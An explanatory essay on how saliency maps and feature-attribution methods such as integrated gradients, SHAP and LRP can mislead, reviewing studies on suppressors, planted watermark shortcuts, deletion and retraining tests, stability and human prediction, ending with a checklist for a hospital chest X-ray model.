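A map that highlights features unrelated to the outcome can mislead people who use it to diagnose faults in models and data, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. A radiologist may reject a model that works well because the map highlights tissue they know is unrelated to cancer. A biologist might spend months on a gene that only helps the model correct for measurement noise. Changing such a feature, called a suppressor, has no effect on the outcome in the real world, even if it would change the model's prediction. The same is true of changing a symptom that the disease causes. Because symptoms are associated with the disease, a map that highlights only features associated with the outcome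 still isn't sufficient for choosing a treatment.

The usual axioms don't prevent these mistakes, since none of them refers to the target. With a fixed baseline of zero, the sensitivity axiom even requires a method to credit the suppressor, $X_2$. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 1$, the input is $(0, 1)$. It differs from the baseline only in $X_2$, and the output also differs, so $X_2$ must get a nonzero score. The statistical association property forbids this, so no method can meet both requirements here, however it is derived.

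Haufe and colleagues propose defining the problem before the method, which requires more mathematics. They want researchers to first find out what a particular group of users needs to know, then turn that into a formal problem, and leave improvements such as robustness until last.

In the work on recourse that they cite as a good example, Karimi and colleagues defined the problem as finding the smallest set of interventions that changes a model's output, given a description of what causes what. They showed that a general solution requires perfect knowledge of those causes, which observational data can't provide. Such a derivation has the benefit of showing users what else they would have to know, whereas the axioms behind IG don't indicate that causes matter.

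### True of the model, false of the world

The strongest reply is that the model does give $X_2$ weight, so a faithful map should show it. Changing only the model's input from $(-1, 2)$ to $(-1, 3)$ raises the output from 1 to 2. But if $X_2$ rises from 2 to 3 in the world, $X_1$ falls to $-2$ and the output stays at 1. If attribution concerns only the program, as Janzing and colleagues hold, the map $(-1, 2)$ is correct, and the error is to read it as a description of the world.

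This reply is right about faithfulness. If the sensor that measures $X_2$ breaks and returns zero, the model outputs $-1$ instead of 1. An engineer needs to know about that dependence, and a map that assigned zero to $X_2$ would hide it. Haufe and colleagues also accept that advice based on a suppressor can work for someone who only wants to change the model's output.

Knowing that a model uses a feature may not be enough to judge the model. Suppose an employer's aptitude test scores women five points lower than equally able men, and a hiring model adds the five points back. A faithful map gives gender a nonzero score, which an auditor may take as proof of discrimination. If the employer then removes gender from the model, the model will rate women too low. *Null importance* explains that demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires predictions to be statistically independent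 of a protected attribute such as gender. If ability doesn't depend on gender, this model meets that standard only because it uses gender.

A method with the statistical association property can fail to highlight features that matter only in combination. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y = X_1 X_2$. Neither feature alone is associated with $Y$, so the method must give both a score of zero, even though together they determine $Y$. This is a serious problem for discovery, because scientists hope to use these models to find such combinations, among other things.

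In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that scoring features one at a time is insufficient, and propose a version of the Shapley value that uses a causal diagram. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Apart from noise, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 therefore suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but 100 grams of carbohydrate would explain it fully. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. The new version calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly. This breaks the link between glucose and breakfast, so breakfast gets no importance. The new version can also credit both factors in the product. However, the user has to supply the diagram, and the scores describe the disease rather than any particular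 trained model.

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, tries to stay closer to the model. It fits a linear approximation to the model near one input, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output in nearby training data. They use this output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task rather than the model. In a test problem with two informative features and a suppressor, PatternLocal gives the suppressor almost no importance. Their proof for this example treats features as correlated in the same way near the input as in the whole dataset, which is a reasonable approximation only if the neighbourhood is wide.

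### Matching the question to the kind of correctness

*Null importance* distinguishes several meanings of "this feature is irrelevant". They give different answers for $X_2$ in Haufe and colleagues' example.

| Question | Answer for $X_2$ | What can help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does editing this input alone change the output? | Yes | The gradient or IG, for some changes |
| Is the feature by itself associated with the outcome? | No | Mutual information |
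| Does it add information when the other features are known? | Yes | A test of conditional independence |
| Would the best model predict less well without it? | Yes | Retraining without the feature |
| Would changing it in the world change the outcome? | No | A randomised experiment |

A rejected loan applicant who wants a different decision from the same model needs to know which changes to the inputs would produce one. A developer who wants to drop an expensive measurement needs to know whether a model retrained without it would do worse. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how it would affect the patient, which no faithful map of a prediction model can show without further assumptions. The auditor in the hiring example needs to know both that the model uses gender and why using it improves the predictions.

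*True to the Model or True to the Data?* also argues that the right scores depend on the purpose. Its loan experiment favoured drawing absent features independently, but its gene discovery experiment favoured drawing them conditionally. The researchers took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional values placed more of the 40 genes near the top, because they shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only some of them. This supports using conditional scores to make a shortlist of genes to test. Conditional scores still aren't safe in general, since they gave the suppressor 0.75 in the earlier example.

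### Maps that follow brightness and edges

Suppressors help the model, but Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suspected that maps also highlight things merely because they stand out in the picture. They had in mind a case from 2019 in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, and the case became a standard example of using maps to find a model's shortcuts. But nobody had checked whether LRP would also have highlighted a watermark that didn't help with the task.

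The researchers took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared in half the pictures of each animal, and in the third version it never appeared. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split.

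The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. These networks scored 0.92 on confounded test pictures, 0.79 on balanced ones and 0.86 on pictures without watermarks. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three.

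Clark and colleagues then computed maps with IG, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever dataset the network was trained on. Across the three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Training on confounded rather than balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

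These percentages come from pictures with and without the watermark, so the large effect of its presence leaves less variation for training to explain. But even among watermarked pictures, the ratios for confounded and balanced networks were hard to tell apart, except with the LRP-alpha-beta rule. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would have had almost no way to tell whether the network had learned a shortcut.

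A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and the LRP-epsilon rule, the bright watermark lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The same happened with IG for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data. With Deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta, the watermark still raised the ratio, which suggests that those methods respond more to edges.

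In a second study, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the brightness of whole images. All the methods except Deconvolution gave the brightness values more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been useful in training.

Part of this follows from the formulas. IG with a black baseline multiplies by pixel values, so bright pixels tend to get large scores. The study also used absolute values, which discard the signs, which change most when a network's parameters change. The result doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful map could reasonably show it. The study tested one kind of network with default settings and left out the plain gradient, which doesn't multiply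 by the input.

The result is still strong evidence against inferring from a highlighted watermark that the network has learned a shortcut. That inference requires the map to look different when the network hasn't learned the shortcut, and these maps looked almost the same either way.

Clark and colleagues warn that the same effect can inflate scores on benchmarks with planted features. If researchers insert a bright artificial lesion into a brain scan, a method that tends to highlight bright, sharp-edged areas will mark the lesion whether or not the network used it. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into their surroundings. CLEVR-XAI is less prone to this problem because the wrong objects in its pictures are conspicuous too.

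## How saliency maps can be tested independently of their derivation

Clark and colleagues could judge the maps of their cat-and-dog networks because they had trained the networks themselves and knew which ones relied on the watermark. Most users don't know what their network relies on, which is why Sixt and Landgraf called the evaluation of explanations circular.

The objection holds for a complete map of an ordinary network, but not for a single claim drawn from it. If a map suggests that a network relies on a watermark, a developer can erase the watermark, run the network again and check whether the output changes. This test doesn't require a list of the pixels that the network used.

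Some tests of saliency maps compare the map with an answer researchers already know, because they built it into the model or can observe it in the model's outputs. Other tests assume what a correct map would do, so their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

| Test | A map does well if | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing high-scored features lowers the output | Assumed: altered inputs reveal what the model used on intact ones |
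| Retraining after deletion | A new model does worse without those features | Assumed: the new model needs what the old one used |
| Planted shortcut | It singles out the shortcut in models that use it | Known, once someone confirms that the model uses it |
| Direct querying | Its claim matches what happens when the feature changes | Known from the model's outputs |
| Stability | It barely changes after a small change elsewhere | Assumed: a correct map would stay the same |
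| Agreement | Other methods give a similar map | Assumed: the methods make different errors |
| Human prediction | People predict the model better with it | Known from the model's outputs |

### Deleting high-scored features

A deletion test replaces pixels one at a time with a neutral value, such as the dataset's average colour, starting with the highest-scored pixel, and records the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the map, and the result is usually summarised as the average drop. Some versions blur whole regions instead. Others start with the lowest-scored pixels, and the output should then fall slowly if the map is good.

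A good result shows that the highlighted pixels, taken together, affect the output on the altered pictures. But those pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in output can come from missingness bias.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether deletion tests agree with one another. They trained a network to 86% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, DTD and a version of SHAP. They also included an edge detector, which does not use the network.

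When the highest-scored pixels were deleted first, gradient times input did best if the gaps were filled with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were filled with random colours. When the lowest-scored pixels were deleted first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and DTD doing best and gradient times input coming last.

The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to uniform areas such as sky, and painting over a few pixels of sky removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP did badly partly because they give some pixels negative scores, so the reversed test begins by removing pixels that supposedly count against the answer. Removing them should raise the output, but it could hardly rise on the 59% of images where the network was already more than 99% confident. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat random deletion.

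The tests were also inconsistent from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. Leaving out the edge detector, which is easy to rank, lowered it to 0.37. So even if a method ranks best on average, a doctor can't assume that its map is the best one for a particular scan. The study used only one network, so it shows that such tests can disagree but not how often they do.

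Deletion tests can also favour a method because it makes the same assumptions as the test. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, consider tests that score a map by how well it predicts the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. For any such test, computing the map with the best possible score is itself an explanation method. With random noise and squared errors, that method is LIME. As the noise approaches zero, it becomes the gradient, and another choice of altered copies gives SHAP. A high score then shows that a map resembles the output of one of these methods, which is the circularity that Sixt and Landgraf had in mind.

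Rawal and colleagues tested whether this matters on cases with a known answer. They used ten models of the kind that Slack and colleagues had built to deceive LIME and SHAP. These models decided loans or rated criminal risk from a protected attribute alone, such as sex or race, but switched to a harmless decoy feature on artificial inputs. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so they knew that those naming the protected attribute were correct.

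One common measure checks how much the output changes when someone alters the feature an explanation ranks highest. On this measure, the correct explanation did not score better than the decoy for three of the ten models. For one credit model, the correct explanation scored 0.032 and the decoy scored 0.148. A companion measure, which alters features ranked as unimportant, failed in the same way for seven of the ten models.

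Their own measure, AXE, succeeded for all ten. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real people most similar in those features, and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction. Because it uses only real people's data, the model's behaviour on artificial inputs can't affect the result. But AXE, too, relies on an assumption, which is that the features that best predict the output are the ones the model uses. In the hospital where a nurse and a doctor always record the same fever, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that ranks the doctor's entry highest, even if the model uses only the nurse's.

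### Retraining after deletion

Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy because it removes information or because the network wasn't trained on images altered this way. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these effects. Researchers compute saliency maps for the whole dataset, replace the highest-scored pixels, up to a fixed share of each image, then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method. They train five networks for each method and each share of pixels to average out random variation between training runs.

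Accuracy fell much further without retraining than with it, which suggests that damage accounts for much of the drop in an ordinary deletion test. Guided Backpropagation and IG did worse than random, since networks retrained without the pixels these methods ranked highest were more accurate than networks retrained without randomly chosen pixels. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed, whether IG, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP had ranked them.

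*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that IG satisfies completeness and sensitivity but still scores poorly on ROAR, and concludes that the field needs benchmarks as well as axioms. The conclusion is right, but a poor ROAR score doesn't prove that a map misrepresents the network it explains.

One reason is that ROAR never tests that network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, and so reflects how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Suppose the hospital's model uses only the nurse's entry. A correct map highlights that entry, but a model retrained without it will use the doctor's entry instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate the correct map as worthless.

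*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that a network retrained on images with deleted pixels can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a map highlights exactly the pixels that make up a dog, deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the network can learn to recognise dogs by that shape.

A map's texture also affects its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. They traced the effect to a bias toward blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets and also in ROAD, a variant of the test. An earlier sign of this bias appeared in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, where smoothing one method's maps brought its results level with Grad-CAM's. IG's maps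 are typically speckled, so some of its poor performance may come from their texture rather than the choice of pixels.

### Planting a shortcut

A planted-shortcut test checks saliency maps against a feature the model is known to use. Researchers train a model on data with an added feature that predicts the label, such as a small mark on most scans of sick patients. They then confirm that the model uses the mark by adding it to some test scans, removing it from others and comparing the outputs. They look at the saliency maps only after this confirmation.

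These tests also need models that don't use the mark, because a saliency method could highlight it regardless. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that rely on the mark and 20 that don't. Reviewers who see only the maps report a shortcut in 18 of the first group and 16 of the second. They catch 90% of the networks that use the mark, but only 18 of the 34 networks they flag, or 53%, actually use it. Because half of all the networks use the mark, seeing it highlighted is almost no evidence that a network relies on it.

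If people can use the maps to detect a planted shortcut with few false alarms, the maps are useful for finding that kind of shortcut in that kind of network. The result may not hold for subtler shortcuts, and a conspicuous planted object can make the maps seem more useful than they are.

Researchers sometimes assume, without checking, that an accurate model must use the intended feature. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy doesn't guarantee this. An experiment in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* has this weakness. It trained a small neural network on data generated from equations in which one variable mattered most, a second mattered less and three others tied for last. The rankings from IG and DeepLIFT had a Spearman correlation of 0.894 with the correct order. That is the best possible result for a method that gives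 all five variables different scores, because the three-way tie rules out a perfect 1. But the correct order came from the equations, not from the trained network, so the test shows that the maps recovered the structure of the data. It establishes that they were faithful to the network only if the network learned that structure.

Comparing rankings can also hide large errors. Rawal and colleagues give the example of linear models with two features. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.99 and 0.01 in another, so the first feature should rank higher in both. An explanation that gets this order right gets a perfect score for both models, even though the second feature has almost no effect in the second model.

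### Changing the feature and running the model

Without a planted answer, the most direct test is to change the suspected feature and run the model again. The best-known success of saliency maps, the discovery of a watermark in horse pictures, is convincing because of this test. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) first used LRP, which highlighted the watermark in the corner of a picture. When they then removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier detected a horse.

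Clark and colleagues' results don't weaken that conclusion, because even if LRP highlights every watermark, the altered pictures show that this classifier used this one. The map helped locate the watermark, which is valuable when a picture has thousands of pixels and nobody suspects the corner, but one success doesn't show how often such maps highlight the right place.

The edit has to change only the feature being tested. If erasing a watermark leaves a smudge, the network may react to the smudge, so it helps to also add the watermark to other pictures. Even when the edit is clean, the result is evidence only about the model, not about the disease.

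Bilodeau and colleagues compared IG and SHAP with guessing, and found the correct answers by querying the model directly. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input with slightly different values of that feature and observed the outputs. With about ten features per table, this took around 200 evaluations of the model for one input. Their SHAP estimates for the tabular data used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background examples, which can take up to 50,000 evaluations.

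They also calculated how many queries a user needs to find out whether any combination of small changes to a group of features affects the output. Suppose there are $p$ features, each of which can change by up to $\delta$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output. The model must also have a known limit $L$ on how fast its output can change. According to their theorem, $n$ randomly chosen queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least

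$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at some point, the limit on its rate of change means it must also differ somewhat throughout a small box around that point. The term with the exponent $p$ is the share of all combinations that lie in the box. The test never gives a false positive, because a positive result requires an observed effect.

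In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels may carry a watermark, each can change by 5%, the output must change by at least 1%, and $L$ is 1. The fraction is 0.4, and $0.4^{10}$ is about 0.0001, so the formula gives about 22,000 queries for a 90% chance of detection. They report roughly 20,000. A single feature would need five queries, while 20 features would need more than 200 million.

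The formula overestimates the chance of finding an effect at the edge of the allowed range, because part of the box lies outside the range. With one feature, the output might stay flat until the last fifth of the range and then rise by 1%. A random query then has a 20% chance of finding the effect, not 40%. With ten features and an effect in one corner, this raises the number of queries needed to about 22 million.

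Most developers don't need to search every combination. To learn whether a network reacts to the removal of a particular watermark, they need to evaluate each picture only twice, with and without the mark. The large numbers apply to someone who wants to rule out every possible effect within the range and knows only a limit on how fast the model's output can change. For most real networks, even that limit is hard to establish.

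### Stability

A stability test changes something that supposedly shouldn't matter and measures how far the map moves. It might add slight noise to the input, retrain the model or add a redundant copy of a feature. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* combines several such tests in an index,

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original map and the new ones. A map that never moves scores 1. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, IG scored 0.992 under noise, 0.987 across training checkpoints and 0.812 with redundant features.

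High scores like these mean that a user who repeats the calculation under slightly different conditions will get much the same map, but not that the map is right. For example, a method that always returns the same map, regardless of the input or the model, is perfectly stable.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* shows that a stable saliency map can be uninformative. On the paper's own index, the constant map scored 1.0 for stability over time, and gradient times input scored only 0.21. But when the researchers used each method to select features for a linear prediction model, the features chosen by gradient times input explained 87% of the variation in the target, while those chosen by the constant map explained none. The paper therefore calls stability necessary but not sufficient. The paper's preferred method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so MCIR's perfect scores aren't an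 experimental finding.

The index can mislead even when the map is not constant. On brain recordings, IG had an average drift of 0.0236 from one moment to the next, which the paper presents as high coherence. Randomly generated explanations drifted by 0.0042, so they were more stable than IG on this measure.

Stability is not always necessary either. Two networks trained on the hospital's data could make identical predictions for every real patient, one using the nurse's entry and the other using the doctor's. A faithful map should change completely between them. A faithful map can also fail the test with redundant features. When *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* duplicated a sensor reading, IG gave the original 0.42 and the copy 0.40, which the paper counts as a fault. But splitting the credit is accurate if the network uses both inputs.

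Noise tests raise a similar problem when the noise changes the prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image's pixels and found that the network misclassified about half of the copies. With values between −0.06 and 0.06, it misclassified 85%. The copies still looked like the original, but a map that changed with them may have correctly reflected a change in the model's behavior.

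Their alternative compares maps only for similar images that receive the same class and a similar score. To find such images, they train a small image generator for each test image, which takes 46 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The ranking of methods under the new measure was the same for a CIFAR-10 network with 84% accuracy and one with 57%, but it changed under older measures. This is an improvement, but the new measure uses the plain distance between maps, so dividing every value in a method's maps by ten would make the method appear ten times as robust.

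The experiments also suggest a conflict between stability and faithfulness. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method, but its scores agreed least with the effect of removing pixels. IG and gradient times input were less stable but agreed better. Agreement was measured with a deletion test, so the conflict may partly reflect that test's faults.

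Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stability" in a sense closer to what a user wants to know. They keep only the highest-scored parts of an image and check whether the prediction stays the same when other parts are restored. In one example, a network classified an image as "goldfish" when it was shown only the quarter that SHAP ranked highest. Restoring one more patch, a sixty-fourth of the image, changed the prediction to "axolotl". Selecting the whole image passes this test trivially, so a good explanation also has to be small.

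They can guarantee this kind of stability, but only by changing the model. The new model runs the old one on many copies of the image, each of which keeps every patch with probability $\lambda$, and averages the results. Its prediction then can't change if fewer than

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

patches return, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its two likeliest classes for the selected patches. With $\lambda = 1/4$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 1.6, so any one patch can return safely. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1/8 with the same probabilities would allow three, though the model then sees much less of each image and may become less accurate. The guarantee answers a definite question, but it covers the averaged model and not the one that the hospital started with.

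### Agreement between methods

Saliency methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, so users often lack the reassurance that agreement might give them. Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP treated the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while IG treated it as evidence for it. The AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for IG, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. Those scores come from only five similar patients, so the difference between SHAP and IG is due to a single patient.

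Disagreement between maps doesn't alone show which map is wrong, and agreement is even harder to interpret. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) borrow from the philosophy of science the idea that scientists trust a result more if they can reach it by several methods prone to different errors.

In a hypothetical example, two methods each predict whether raising a dose would raise a model's output, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree.

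Many saliency methods are not independent of each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For the drug whose effect peaks at a dose of 0.75, all complete methods give the same score of $+1$, so a doctor who treated each score as separate evidence for a higher dose would still be wrong. Agreement between a map and a deletion test is also weak evidence if both measure responses to the same artificial inputs.

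Besides matching maps, Schuster and Boge therefore ask that each method first give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. The methods should also stop agreeing when the predictions or models they explain differ substantially. Combined with the randomization test, these requirements would reveal when two methods agree only because both trace edges.

These conditions are sensible, but Schuster and Boge go too far in calling consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy. A developer who can run a model can check many claims about it directly. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how strongly their conditions correlate with correct explanations. Researchers could measure this with planted shortcuts.

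### Predicting what the model will do

A saliency map can pass every test of faithfulness without helping people understand the model. Human prediction tests, also called forward simulation, measure whether maps help. Participants see inputs with their maps and predict the model's answers, and researchers check these predictions against the actual answers. If participants predict more accurately than people without maps, the maps helped them understand something about the model.

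Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this test because people can often guess the answer from the picture. Baer and colleagues report that earlier studies compared methods whose maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so nobody could tell whether correctness affected the results. One of those studies used several image tasks and found no clear link between measures of correctness and people's ability to predict a model's output.

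Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the data, the classifier and the maps. Each of their 200 participants saw jagged curves and had to predict whether a simulated AI would label them A or B. A peak at one place in the curve meant A, and a valley there meant B. The curves also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the one that counted. The heatmap showed where to look but not which label the feature indicated. In one group it covered the right place exactly, and in the others the researchers shifted it so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%.

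Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly affected accuracy, but not proportionally. Reducing correctness from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Reducing it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because accuracy was already close to chance. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to the people who use the maps.

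With fully correct maps, some participants predicted the AI very well and others did little better than chance, a difference the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so good predictions don't guarantee that someone can explain the rule.

The experiment isolates the effect of a map's correctness, but this makes it less realistic. The participants were not specialists, and no real saliency method produced the maps. An experienced radiologist might ignore a misplaced heatmap or learn more from a correct one. Every group had a map, so the study can't show how much a map helps compared with none.

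The researchers also asked participants to rate how well they understood the AI and how good the explanations were. These ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they find the maps helpful could therefore get reassuring answers about maps that are wrong.

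## What to require before using saliency maps in a high-stakes decision

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Radiographers mark the patient's side with a lead letter, R or L, which appears white on the film. The emergency department uses a different style of letter from the outpatient clinic, and far more of its patients have a collapsed lung. The network could therefore do well partly by recognizing the style of the letter. A saliency map for one film highlights the letter.

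A cautious hospital would take these steps, in this order:

1. Write down the conclusion that someone will draw from the map.
2. Ask whether running the model on altered films would settle the matter without a map.
3. If maps are still useful, check that the method's assumptions hold on this network.
4. Decide which error rates the decision can tolerate.
5. Measure those rates on cases with known answers, using this model and this kind of data.
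6. Record the method, the baseline and the settings.
7. Repeat the checks after each model update and at each new site.

A derivation helps mostly with the third step, because it lists some of the things to check.

### Writing down the conclusion

A highlighted letter could lead someone to any of these conclusions:

- The score for this film would change if the letter did.
- The network relies on the letter in films generally.
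- The network will do worse at a hospital with different letters.
- The score for this film is wrong.

One can be true while the others are false. The network may respond to the letter in this film and still reach the right diagnosis, because the collapsed lung is obvious too.

People easily move from a conclusion about particular images to one about the model in general. *ExSum* (2022) describes a set of COVID-19 X-rays in which most positive images carry one hospital's watermark. It notes that when people say a model relies on the watermark, they mean on any image that contains it, not just a few. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the letter R on a COVID-19 patient's film, and the paper concludes from the map that the network "heavily uses it". That may be true, but Clark and colleagues found that watermarks were highlighted whether or not a network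 had learned to exploit them, so the map alone is poor evidence that the network uses the letter.

A better conclusion specifies the feature, the change and the size of the effect. For example, a test can disprove the claim that replacing an emergency letter with a clinic letter changes the predicted probability by at least 5 percentage points in more than one film in 20.

Different users need different conclusions from an explanation. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all three of their example users: a regulator who asks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a doctor who wants to rule out features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to drop unused inputs.

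Good ratings can also be irrelevant to the decision. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray network an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, but the network had classified all 100 images correctly. We can't tell from these ratings whether the maps look different when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor would need a warning.

### Swapping the marker

Without a saliency map, someone can test whether the letter affects the score by pasting the letter from a clinic film over the one on an emergency film, running the network on both versions and comparing the scores.

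*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this test on real networks. The researchers used saliency maps to find image regions that might affect the prediction, then edited those regions to check. They swapped the side markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The kind of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other kind lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less. The maps had also often highlighted the shoulders, so the researchers moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the film, which also raised the predicted odds.

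The control shows how much of the change comes from the pasting itself. Suppose swapping letters on 200 films shifts the predicted probability by 12 percentage points on average, while swapping random patches shifts it by 2. Then most of the effect comes from the letter. If both shifts were 12 points, the hospital would have learned only that its network reacts to pasted patches.

If someone already suspects a particular feature, a saliency map adds nothing to a well-controlled swap of that feature. Maps could still help find shortcuts that nobody suspects, though this is harder. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studied this problem using models that estimate age from X-rays of children's hands. The researchers trained the models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and ran a blinded study of whether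 people could detect this from explanations. One of their measures uses only images without the planted signal, since a person who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at an image that contains it. The paper concludes that the explanations may be ineffective for finding shortcuts that people don't already suspect.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness or contrast, have no location for a saliency map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks as detectors for particular shortcuts of this kind. If a detector can separate the COVID-positive films in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the public COVIDx collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach examines the data, so it doesn't show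 whether a given network takes the shortcut, but a hospital can use it to find shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

### Checking the method on this network

If the hospital still wants to use integrated gradients to look for unexpected shortcuts, the usual black baseline is a bad choice because it gives dark pixels scores close to zero. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air, which looks dark on the film, while the letter is white and can get large scores. Using an average of healthy films as the baseline would avoid this fault. The hospital should also check that the scores sum to the right total, that they stay the same when the path has more points, and that the map changes when someone randomizes the model's last layer or asks about a different finding.

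Results from other hospitals' networks can't replace these checks. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, failed the randomization test on both. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on images of bones and joints, where XRAI passed the sensitivity test. No method met all four criteria in either study.

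Another useful check is whether a map changes when predictions get worse. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to X-rays that cut a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of films picked out the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so a reader could not reliably detect the problem from either the map or the film.

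### Setting error rates and counting cases

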